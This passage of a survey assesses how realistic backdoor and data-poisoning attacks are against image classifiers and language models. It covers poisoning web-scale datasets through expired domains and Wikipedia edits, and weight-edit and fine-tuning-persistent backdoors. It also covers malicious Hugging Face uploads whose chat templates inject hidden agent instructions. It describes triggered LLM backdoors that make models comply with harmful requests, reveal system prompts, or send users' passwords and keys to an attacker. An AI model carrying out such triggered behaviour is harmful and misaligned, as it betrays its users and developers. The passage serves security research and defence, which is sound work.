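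The number of poisoned images has a similar effect. Tajalli and colleagues also ran the attacks on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, BadNets reached an ASR of 86.7% and Narcissus only 13.6%. Narcissus reached 86.1% at a rate of 5%, which is about 17 times as many images. (They tried only these two rates, so a rate below 5% might have been enough.) To succeed about 86% of the time on this dataset, BadNets has to falsify labels and Narcissus has to alter more images, so neither attack assumes strictly less access than the other. On CIFAR-10, Narcissus reached 98.9% at the lower rate, so it does not need the extra images there. A claim that one attack assumes less than another should therefore specify the dataset and the success rate.

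Tajalli and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the attacks, because an attacker with more access can use that access to reduce a particular footprint. Of the ten attacks, Grond leaves the smallest footprint in the weights, but its attacker could adjust the weights during training, which a BadNets attacker who only supplies data could not do.

### Correct labels and control of training

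A clean-label attack can assume a powerful attacker, even though clean labels often suggest a weak one. Grond's attacker provides pretrained networks to users, and Xu and colleagues assume white-box access to the training process, the training data and the weights.

The attacker first optimizes a faint trigger and adds it to some images of the target class. A data contributor with a substitute network could also take these steps.

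The next part requires control of training. After each pass through the data, the attacker estimates how strongly each channel of the network (a unit that detects one kind of feature) could amplify changes in its input. If a channel's estimate is more than three standard deviations above the average for its layer, the attacker replaces that channel's weights with the layer's mean. Repeating this after every pass spreads the backdoor across the network. Someone who only contributed images could not do this. Their poisoned images might still plant a backdoor, but it would not be spread across the network in the way Xu and colleagues designed Grond to achieve.

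An attacker with this much control can also change the labels, and Xu and colleagues tested a version of Grond that does so. They point out that false labels make the attack simpler because the attacker can poison images from any class. This version achieved a very high ASR with one target class. The standard version keeps the correct labels by choice, so they are not evidence of a limit on what the attacker can do.

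It is also unclear whom Grond's correct labels would deceive. Gao and colleagues observe that, except in data collection, attackers are very unlikely to show the defender their poisoned examples. Correct labels would help if someone who downloaded the network demanded to see the training data, but Grond and Narcissus would still not be comparable in access, because the Narcissus attacker leaves the training to the victim.

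### Presenting the trigger

A backdoor is useless to the attacker until an input with the trigger reaches the network. Gao and colleagues distinguish between digital attacks, in which the attacker changes the pixels of the input, and physical attacks, in which the trigger is an object in front of a camera and the attacker cannot edit the resulting image. Which is realistic depends on how the network receives its inputs. An attacker who uploads a picture to a website or submits a file to a malware scanner controls everything in the file, while one who walks past a surveillance camera can change only the scene in front of it.

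A physical trigger has to work despite camera noise and changes in brightness, angle and distance. Wenger and colleagues used accessories such as glasses as triggers for face recognition, and another group used facial expressions. Gao and colleagues consider physical attacks more realistic and dangerous than digital ones. In an early example, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign, but one successful photograph does not show how often the trigger would work from a moving car.

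These conditions favour visible triggers. Gao and colleagues argue that an invisible trigger is unlikely to survive variations in angle, distance and light, and would not help an attacker who wants to get past face recognition by wearing something. They add that invisible triggers resemble noise, so defences developed against adversarial examples, such as noise reduction, may remove them.

An attack can become less realistic as its trigger becomes harder to see. An attacker can use a sticker as a BadNets patch. WaNet warps the whole image and BppAttack reduces its colours, so the attacker has to edit the picture after the camera has taken it. Both methods are among the least visible in Tajalli and colleagues' measurements, but they would be difficult to use against a camera whose output the attacker cannot reach. In that setting, BadNets assumes less access than WaNet, both to plant the backdoor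 and to activate it.

A visible trigger does not always arouse suspicion. Many people wear glasses, and Gao and colleagues describe such accessories as "perceptible but inconspicuous". They also note that many systems run without human supervision. A passer-by might find a sticker on a road sign odd, but the operator of a self-driving car would not learn of it unless the system raised an alert. The stealthiness of a physical trigger depends on who would see it and whether they would have a reason to act, which the number of changed pixels does not measure.

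Some attacks use one trigger in training and another afterwards. In the "hidden trigger" attack of Saha and others, the poisoned training images show no visible trigger, but the network's internal representation of them is much the same as for images with one. The visible trigger then activates the backdoor even though it never appeared in the training set. This makes the poisoned data hard to spot and still gives the attacker a robust trigger for physical use. However, the attacker has to know which model the victim will use, because the internal representation depends on the model.

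A person cannot control exactly where a sticker will appear in surveillance footage, so Salem and others trained networks to respond to triggers that vary in pattern and position. Gao and colleagues list this attack under outsourcing, where the attacker runs the training. The hidden trigger and the varying trigger are both easier to deliver, but the hidden trigger requires more knowledge when the attacker plants the backdoor, and the varying trigger, as Gao and colleagues classify it, requires more control.

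## Testing realism when the victim collects training data

An attacker who can only contribute training examples can't control what happens to them afterwards. For the attack to work, the victim has to collect the examples, some of them have to pass the victim's filters, and the network has to learn the backdoor from those that remain. Most attack papers test only the last step, because the researchers add the poisoned examples directly to a dataset they already have.

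### Getting collected

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from the original sites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that domain names expire, and that whoever buys an expired name decides which pictures later downloaders receive from it. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of the roughly 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

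To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought expired domains from ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted a download only if the visitor requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, and they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server returned an error instead of an image, so they did not poison any of the downloads.

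An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Developers who train on it use complete copies that the site releases twice a month, and the site copies its articles in a predictable order. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. From past editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into a median of 8.2% for the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker below these figures.

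This is evidence that attackers had an opportunity, not that they used it. The researchers searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and begun to serve different pictures. The one suspicious case was a domain speculator who was showing advertisements.

Six of the ten datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that change whenever a file changes, so a downloader can reject replaced images. But the check also rejects images that have only been resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The realism of the domain attack therefore depends partly on whether a particular victim will discard more than half of the available images to prevent it.

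### Getting past the filters

Language models, which learn to continue text, go through a long first stage of training called pretraining, mostly on text from the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a malicious comment on a web page would end up in that text. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

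= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first figure comes from about 182,000 pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. For the second, the researchers replaced real comments in saved pages with their own, then ran the software that extracts a page's plain text. The third combines the pass rates of three filters, which kept 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them.

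This result means an attacker needs roughly 750 attempts to get one poisoned page into the training data. Most attempts fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 25 attempts for each success, provided Common Crawl visits those pages.

The estimate applies to the filters of one openly documented dataset, and other developers may filter differently. Graf and colleagues also posted nothing on live sites, so they could not measure how many comments a site's own bot protection would block. They did find that automated advertisements fail as a route into the training data, because their text is missing from the plain text that the software extracts.

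The content of the poison also matters, because some developers have a model rephrase web pages before training. In the researchers' test, rephrasing removed the effect of unnatural text, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but preserved about two thirds of the false claims written in ordinary prose.

### Getting learned: image attacks under a common test

Even when poisoned images reach the training set, an attack's published success rate may not carry over to another victim. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) recreated the setups of several published attacks, then changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials for most experiments and chose the classes and images at random, whereas some of the original papers had used a single pair of classes.

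Two of the attacks were clean-label backdoors, the method of Turner and others and the hidden trigger attack of Saha and others.

| Condition | Turner and others | Saha and others |
|---|---|---|
| Recreated original setup | 86% | 69% |
| Normalized images, with random flips and crops during training | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet18 as the victim's network | 80% | 18% |
| Each pixel value changed by at most 8 of 255 levels | 10% | 59% |
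| Victim's architecture differs from the one used to make the poison | 86% (already true of the original setup) | 2% |

Random flips and crops are routine in image training, so a real victim would probably use them. Either attack could look stronger, depending on which condition a researcher chose.

The researchers then tested the attacks on a common benchmark. Each attacker could alter 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, within the limit of 8 levels, and the victim trained a new network from scratch. The Turner attack succeeded in 1.0% of trials and the Saha attack in 2.7%. With a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, there was no clear difference between the two attacks, compared with the original gap of 17 points.

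The benchmark also included attacks without a trigger, each aimed at a single image. On CIFAR-10, the best of these was Witches' Brew, which succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Bullseye Polytope. On Tiny-ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope did better, with 44% against 32% for Witches' Brew, but that test had only 25 trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

These figures describe the methods of 2021, not clean-label backdoors in general. Narcissus, published a year later, succeeded on CIFAR-10 with only 25 poisoned images. But later benchmarks still show how much a ranking depends on the test. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) covers models that take both images and text. Several image triggers performed poorly when the attacker poisoned 1% of the data, but all of them achieved a high ASR at about 5%, so a ranking at 1% would have separated triggers that hardly differed at the higher rate.

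### Why a rate alone misleads

Two papers that compare attacks at the same poisoning rate could reach opposite conclusions if their datasets differ in size. Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed the rate at 1% and varied the dataset from 500 images, 5 of them poisoned, to 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. The success rate of the Turner attack, in its original setup, rose from 6% to 92%. Of two attacks without triggers, feature collision rose from 46% to 78%, while convex polytope fell from 100% to 26%.

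The number of poisoned examples describes what the attacker has to achieve better than the poisoning rate does, because a rate of 0.3% is 150 images on CIFAR-10 but more than a million on LAION-400M.

The rate is still useful for judging the risk of discovery. If a defender can recognize poisoned images and examines 100 images at random, the chance of finding at least one poisoned image is 26% at a rate of 0.3% (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰) and over 99% at a rate of 5%. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) says most experiments use low rates because an attacker who only supplies data must avoid alerting the model builder. A malicious model builder doesn't have this constraint and could poison the entire dataset.

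Neither the count nor the overall rate shows how the poison is spread across classes. Guo and colleagues therefore define a second ratio for each class *k*:

class poisoning ratio = *P*ₖ / (*P*ₖ + *B*ₖ)

Here *P*ₖ is the number of poisoned examples labelled as class *k*, and *B*ₖ is the number of untouched examples with that label. At an overall poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, a clean-label attacker alters half of the 5,000 images in the target class. A dirty-label attacker adds 2,500 relabelled images from other classes to the 5,000 genuine ones, which gives a ratio of 2,500 / 7,500.

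| Overall rate on CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images | Share of the target class, clean-label | Share of the target class, dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 150 | 3% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 50% | 33% |

For a clean-label attack on a dataset with *C* equal classes, the class ratio is *C* times the overall rate. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so an overall rate of 0.3% means poisoning 60% of the target class. An overall rate of 5% is impossible because the whole class makes up only 0.5% of the data.

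Papers on clean-label attacks often quote the class ratio, which makes their figures look high beside those of dirty-label attacks. Guo and colleagues describe an attack by Barni and others that poisons 20% or 30% of the target class with a faint ramp or wave pattern. With ten equal classes, 20% of one class would be 2% of the dataset. A later attack by Ning and others poisoned only 0.5% of the target class and reached an ASR above 90%. Alberti and others instead changed one pixel in every image of the target class. The network came to depend on that pixel and could no longer recognize images of the class without it.

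Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and recorded the sources of the first 100 results. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 results, depending on the class, and the five largest together supplied at most 36, for "dog". By this measure, one website could plausibly provide 3% of a class, but 50% would take more than the five largest sources combined. The search was small, and an attacker can buy several domains or open many accounts. Even so, a clean-label result with 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned (3% of one class) is much better evidence of a practical threat than one with 5% poisoned (50% of one class).

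### A near-constant number of documents for language models

If a successful attack required a fixed share of the training data, larger language models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

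The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

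Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. If the attack's success had depended on that share, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of an existing model and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. They also tested fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on selected examples. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

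The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant across dataset sizes but varies with the behaviour and setup, so a count measured for one behaviour is a poor guide to another. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), about 50 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make models with 1 to 8 billion parameters start complying with harmful requests when a trigger was present. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden calls to software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on one model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

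The figure of 250 also leaves out the attempts needed to get the documents collected. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents included, which they consider feasible with automated posting. But their test comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, much of it gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant the same backdoor, or that long stretches of gibberish would pass the filters as often as the test comments did.

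Souly and colleagues also did not determine whether such a backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant. Further pretraining on clean data weakened their language-switching backdoor, though the speed of this varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor from pretraining through to a finished agent. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run the attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the ASR after post-training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7%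 for the largest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. These figures are higher than a usual ASR would be, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them worked.

All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not test whether the required number of poisoned documents stays constant as datasets grow. Its 0.1% poisoning rate amounts to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. The largest model still had an ASR above zero at a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier budget. However, the headline figure of 92.7% comes from the 0.1% rate. Placing that much poison would take roughly 1.5 billion attempts, assuming about 50 tokens per comment and 750 attempts for each comment that survives.

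Post-training had a different effect on the poison that Graf and colleagues tested, which made models favour one company over another without any trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, pretraining raised this preference by 19 percentage points in their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean data, compared with 7.4 of 18.6 points in their smallest model. Larger models thus lost more of this effect, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments they kept more of the backdoor. The results may differ because clean fine-tuning data rarely includes the trigger, so it changes how a model answers ordinary questions but does little to correct its behaviour when the trigger appears. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

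### Who assigns the labels

Dirty-label attacks need few examples and little preparation, but they work only if someone accepts the false labels. Guo and colleagues consider such attacks likely to fail if the trainer inspects the data, unless the mislabelled examples are rare enough to go unnoticed. Whether clean-label attacks are more realistic depends on how the victim obtains labels.

If contributors label their own examples, as users do when they tag photographs, an attacker can supply false labels. So can a participant in federated learning, who labels private data that nobody else sees. If the victim's staff label every image, the attacker has to use a clean-label method or deceive the staff about what an image shows.

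Web datasets fit neither description, because software copies each caption from the page where it found the image. The attacker who buys expired domains cannot edit these captions, but can choose domains by the captions attached to their images, then replace the images so that the captions become false. Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of cases, the trained network gave a particular image their chosen wrong label. This attack had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor, but it shows that an outsider who cannot write labels may still be able to create false ones.

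Correct labels are also of little use if the image looks wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some supposedly clean methods obviously distorted images, leaving one cat unrecognizable. A person labelling that image might discard it or choose a different class. The researchers' benchmark therefore limits how far each pixel may change.

Clean-label attacks vary in how much the attacker must know about the victim's network. The Turner attack requires less knowledge than Gao and colleagues claimed. In a recreation of the original setup, it succeeded even though the attacker generated the poison using a different architecture from the victim's. The hidden trigger attack depends on knowing the architecture.

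| Attack | Who assigns the labels | Poisoned images | Success rate | Dependence on the victim's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Attacker | 150 of 50,000 | 100% | None |
| Blend, with sunglasses | Attacker | 57 of about 600,000 | Over 90% | None |
| Narcissus | Victim | 25 of 50,000 | 97% | Attacker computes the trigger on a substitute network |
| Turner and others | Victim | 500 of 50,000 | 86%, or 1% with random flips and crops | Works on a different architecture |
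| Saha and others | Victim | 800 of 50,000 | 69%, or 2% on a different architecture | Strong |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between the success rates mean little. Narcissus needs fewer images than BadNets used here, so the number of images does not distinguish the two kinds of attack. If the victim accepts labels from contributors, BadNets and Blend are more realistic because the attacker does not have to train or imitate any network. If the victim labels the images carefully, both would probably fail, and Narcissus is the strongest candidate in the table.

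## Testing realism when the attacker supplies or alters the model

An attacker who delivers a finished network does not need a victim to collect, keep and train on poisoned examples. The attacker can measure the attack success rate before delivery and try again if it is too low. But the attacker cannot be sure whether anyone will accept the network, what they will check first, or whether the backdoor will survive any further training. An attacker who alters a network already in use avoids these problems but needs access to the machine it runs on.

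### Outsourced training

Gu and colleagues describe outsourced training as a formal exchange. The user sends the trainer a description of the network, and the trainer returns a set of weights, Θ′. The user accepts them if

accuracy(Θ′, *V*) ≥ *a*

where *V* is a set of labelled examples that the user has kept back and *a* is the lowest acceptable accuracy. The user might take *a* from a contract, from experience with similar tasks or from a simpler network trained in-house.

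A malicious trainer controls everything about the training except the architecture, and so cannot use the easiest design, which is to attach a second network that detects the trigger. The trainer also never sees *V*, but this hardly matters because *V* does not contain the trigger. Inspecting the training data would not help the user, because the trainer adds the triggered images to a separate copy and the user's copy stays clean.

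A training provider has the necessary access by definition, so the realism of this setting depends on whether the provider would misuse that access or let an intruder in. The evidence from Gu and colleagues is about demand. Two days before the 2017 deadline of a major machine learning conference, the price of renting an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached $144 an hour, the maximum possible. This suggests that many researchers depend on other people's computers. However, customers who rent a machine usually run their own training code, so the provider has less direct control than a service that trains the model for them.

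### Poisoned training code

People who train their own networks still depend on other people's software. The blind backdoor exploits this by making a single training run serve two purposes. In simplified form, the altered code computes the loss as

*L* = *a* · loss(*x*, *y*) + *b* · loss(*x*′, *t*)

where *x* is one of the victim's images, *y* is its correct label, *x*′ is a copy with the trigger, *t* is the attacker's label, and *a* and *b* set the balance between the two tasks. The victim's training procedure reduces *L* as usual, and the network learns both tasks.

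The victim can inspect the data, the code and the finished network, but only the code contains direct evidence of the attack. Comparing the installed library with a reviewed version could reveal the change. The extra copies also add computation to every training step, which a careful user might notice.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) cites a precedent from outside machine learning, the 2024 compromise of xz-utils, a widely used compression tool. The compromise shows that an attacker can get malicious code into a public software package, but gaining the necessary trust took about two years of social engineering.

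### A downloaded model used as it is

Someone who publishes a network controls its weights, its architecture and every file that comes with it. Someone who downloads it can measure its accuracy on private data or on the public validation set that usually accompanies it. They can also verify its checksum, a short code computed from the file. Tanveer notes that a checksum from the same untrusted source shows only that the file matches what the publisher supplied. A digital signature can establish who published a model but not how it behaves.

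The publisher can add a backdoor to a network someone else trained. Xu and colleagues describe several attacks that directly edit an existing network's weights. Most require some clean images from the network's task to work out which weights to change, but DFBA requires none. It takes over a path of neurons through the network. The first responds to the trigger, the later ones amplify the signal and pass it on, and the end of the path raises the target class's score. Because the path uses only one neuron per layer, the network stays nearly as accurate as before.

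There is good evidence that attackers can publish malicious models and get people to download them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Two attackers had uploaded malicious language models to five of them. Together the five had 2,428 downloads, although the number of people affected may be lower. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198) describes an earlier case, a fake copy of a well-known Chinese model that appeared on the site on 27 March 2026. Loading it could run the attacker's code on the user's computer. Three days later halaali198 reported it, and it was soon gone from the site.

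None of these attacks relied on a backdoor in the weights. One of the attackers in Düzgün's scan hid a Windows program at the end of the model file, in a part that the software that loads the model never reads. The other altered the chat template, a small program that formats the user's message before the model processes it. When the message contained a certain phrase, the template added a hidden instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. To the user, this would look much like a backdoor with a trigger, even though the network itself had no backdoor.

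These cases show that attackers can get this access, but they are little evidence of how common weight backdoors are. Düzgün's scan checked for suspicious templates and hidden data, so it would have missed an attack such as DFBA. The cases also suggest that attackers who can upload a model have simpler options than editing its weights. A weight backdoor's main advantage is that it is harder to find, since anyone can open and read a chat template.

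### Weight edits in open-weight language models

Tanveer's study, published in November 2026, tests how easily someone could backdoor a published language model by changing a small number of weights. It covers 18 models with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. The attack repeatedly adjusts the weights that most affect how likely the model is to produce a chosen text after the trigger.

Eight of the 18 models produced the whole text at the standard edit size, and two more did so with larger edits. The trigger also mattered, since Gemma-2 failed with one but succeeded with three others. Tanveer generally made one attempt per model and setting, and counted a success if the text appeared in that single response, so these results are not success rates over repeated trials. Some of the failures were incomplete runs.

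The least noticeable edit was to Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters. It changed about 0.0002% of them, or roughly 5,600 numbers, and took less than six minutes. To look for side effects, Tanveer compared the original and edited models' predictions of the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

Here *p*(*w*) and *q*(*w*) are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to token *w*. The result is zero if the predictions are identical. It averaged 0.000015 over eight test prompts, and the most likely token was always the same for both models. But eight prompts are very few, and the test did not compare complete answers.

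Tanveer made this comparison for six edited models, and only Phi-2 stayed below the chosen limit of 0.01. Editing Phi-4-mini raised its perplexity on the test prompts from 33 to almost 10,900, so ordinary users would probably notice that something was wrong.

The Phi-2 backdoor did very little, too. It printed a short marker, and an attempt to make the same model request the use of a software tool failed after 10,000 steps. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B did produce such requests, but whether a request has any effect depends on the permissions of the software that receives it. Rounding Phi-2's weights to 8-bit precision also stopped it from producing the full marker. Many people run models at reduced precision to save memory, so some victims might disable a backdoor like this by accident. (Tanveer only simulated the rounding and did not test the compressed formats that people usually download.)

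### Forensic detection of weight edits

A defender who has a trusted copy of the original model can compare its weights with those of the suspect model. Tanveer measured how much each row of weights had changed and flagged rows more than three standard deviations above the average. The largest change in Phi-2 was 226 standard deviations above the average, even though the edit barely affected results on the eight test prompts.

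Comparing a model's weights with those of a clean original can show that someone has altered the model but not whether they meant harm, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights. In a test on a Llama model, the largest change was 14.1 standard deviations above average after harmless fine-tuning and 14.6 after fine-tuning on poisoned data. If the attacker trained the model from scratch, the comparison is impossible because no clean original exists.

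Tanveer built a scanner that can work without a clean copy. It gives the model rare tokens that might be triggers and looks for dangerous responses, such as requests to run a program. The table shows how it classified 22 models.

| Model | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner's strongest verdict was accurate in this test, but the scanner cleared none of the 22 models, so a repository that held back every suspicious upload would have held back all of them. Tanveer also refined the scanner's rules using some of these models, so it may do worse on new ones. Even if all the models had been new, no false alarms from the strongest verdict among 17 clean models would be compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 16%. The scanner gives its strongest verdict only to responses that look like actions, so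 it would be less useful against a backdoor that makes a model give subtly wrong answers.

An attacker could try to make the edit less conspicuous. Tanveer completed nine runs that limited how much the weights could stand out, and none produced the target text. This suggests that hiding the edit from a weight comparison makes this method much less effective. However, cryptographers have designed other backdoors that no efficient test should be able to detect.

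### Transfer learning and unknown labels

Many people use transfer learning to adapt a downloaded network to their own task. They typically keep the early layers, which detect general features such as edges and shapes, and replace or retrain the later ones. The attacker controls the original network but not this second stage of training. The victim can check the accuracy of both the original and the adapted network.

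Adapting the model to a new task creates two problems for the attacker. Retraining may erase the weights the backdoor depends on. Replacing the output layer removes the target class, and the attacker may not know which classes the victim will use instead. For example, a backdoor that makes a network label triggered images as "speed limit" has no obvious target class once the network is adapted to diagnose skin conditions.

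Gu and colleagues therefore set the attacker a more modest goal in this setting, which is to make the adapted network answer differently from a clean network adapted in the same way. They tested this by retraining their backdoored classifier of US traffic signs to recognize Swedish ones. The trigger then reduced accuracy by 25% on average. Part of the backdoor had survived, but it now caused errors instead of the specific answer the attacker wanted.

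The Trojaning attack, often called TrojanNN, has the same limitation. It makes selected neurons respond strongly to the trigger and connects them to one of the network's existing classes. Abbasi and colleagues write that such attacks survive fine-tuning and transfer learning. The full backdoor can survive if the victim keeps the output layer. Once the victim replaces that layer, the neurons may still respond to the trigger, but the new layer determines how their response affects the prediction.

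The model-reuse attack of Ji and others uses no trigger. The attacker chooses inputs in advance, such as a photograph of one patient's skin, and alters the early layers so that they represent these inputs much like examples of the class the attacker wants. A new output layer is then likely to assign the inputs to that class, even though the attacker doesn't know how the victim will train it. This solves the problem of the victim replacing the output layer, but the attack affects only the chosen inputs, so its success rate is not comparable with an ASR.

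Yao and others introduced latent backdoors, which use a trigger to target a class that the published network does not yet have. For example, an attacker might expect a company to adapt a face recognition network to its own staff and choose one employee as the target. Using pictures of that employee, the attacker trains the early layers to represent any face with the trigger as if it were the employee's, then removes the employee from the list of classes. The published network has no complete backdoor to find, because the backdoor works only after the victim adds the employee as a class and trains the new output layer.

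Of the three, only the latent backdoor can give an attacker both a reusable trigger and a chosen answer after the victim replaces the output layer. But the attacker has to guess one of the victim's future classes and have examples of it. The altered layers also have to stay mostly unchanged, so the attack can fail if the victim retrains more of the network than the attacker expected. Abbasi and colleagues describe later attacks that try to relax these conditions. Some put the backdoor in general-purpose image encoders so that classifiers for many tasks inherit it, and others place it in deeper layers to make it harder to erase.

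### Persistence through fine-tuning

Language models mostly avoid the problem of unknown labels. They output text, so a developer can fine-tune one for a new task without removing its ability to produce the attacker's chosen words. For example, the backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) makes a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, when the input reaches a certain length. The model still did this about 40% of the time after it was fine-tuned for the unrelated task of sorting news articles by topic. It sorted the articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor.

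Developers do build products this way. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the company Cursor trained from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. They tested what would happen if a starting model had a backdoor. When a comment in a piece of code triggered their backdoor, a software agent running the model sent the attacker a file of passwords and keys. The attacker knew the developer's intended type of task and the agent software the model would run in, but not the developer's training data.

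The developer fine-tuned the model on examples of successful work, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks. Both stages used only clean data. The ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 100% before this training. The table shows its ASR afterward, along with the results for PersistBD, a version the attacker had prepared to last longer.

| Model size | Backdoor | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
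|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion parameters | PersistBD | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion parameters | PersistBD | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion parameters | PersistBD | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the drop in the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR), and the reinforcement learning that followed hardly changed it. Each figure comes from 100 prompts with one attempt at each, so a change of one or two points means little. Even an ASR of 7% could be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

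A simple approximation helps explain why some backdoors last longer. Let *B* be the model's loss on the backdoor task, which is low when the backdoor works well. After one small training step on clean data,

new *B* ≈ old *B* − *η* (*g*_b · *g*_c)

where *η* is the size of the step, and *g*_b and *g*_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, meaning the directions in which each rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, clean training weakens it. PersistBD therefore trains the model further before release, to lower *B* and bring the gradients closer together.

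*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea to the choice of trigger. It assumes the attacker cannot foresee how the victim will fine-tune the model. Its analysis suggests that training methods designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills can help preserve a backdoor.

These results make inherited backdoors more plausible, but the largest model in Zhan and colleagues' experiments lost most of its measured programming ability when they added one. It solved 33.7% of a standard set of 300 programming tasks before the change, 6.7% with the ordinary backdoor, and 5.3% with PersistBD. A developer who compared these scores with those published for the original would probably reject the model. The same check could not have revealed a loss in the 7-billion-parameter model, because the original solved none of the tasks. The trigger's position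 also mattered. When it appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, the final ASR for the 7-billion-parameter model was 2% with the ordinary backdoor and 42% with PersistBD.

### Bit flips in memory

An attacker can also alter the copy of the network in a computer's memory and leave the file on disk unchanged. The victim may have trained the network honestly and tested it thoroughly, but only a check of the running copy could reveal the change.

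In *TBT* (2019), Rakin and others calculated which 84 of a ResNet-18 classifier's 88 million bits to flip, and flipping them made the classifier assign 92% of test images to the target class. They did not flip the bits in physical memory, which is difficult because Rowhammer can change only certain bits. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found only about 0.05% of memory cells vulnerable. At that rate, an attacker who needs to flip one particular bit in a 4,096-byte page of memory would have to search about 2,000 pages to find a suitable one. If two particular bits in the same page have to flip, and vulnerable cells are spread at random, the attacker would have to search about 4 million pages, or 16 gigabytes.

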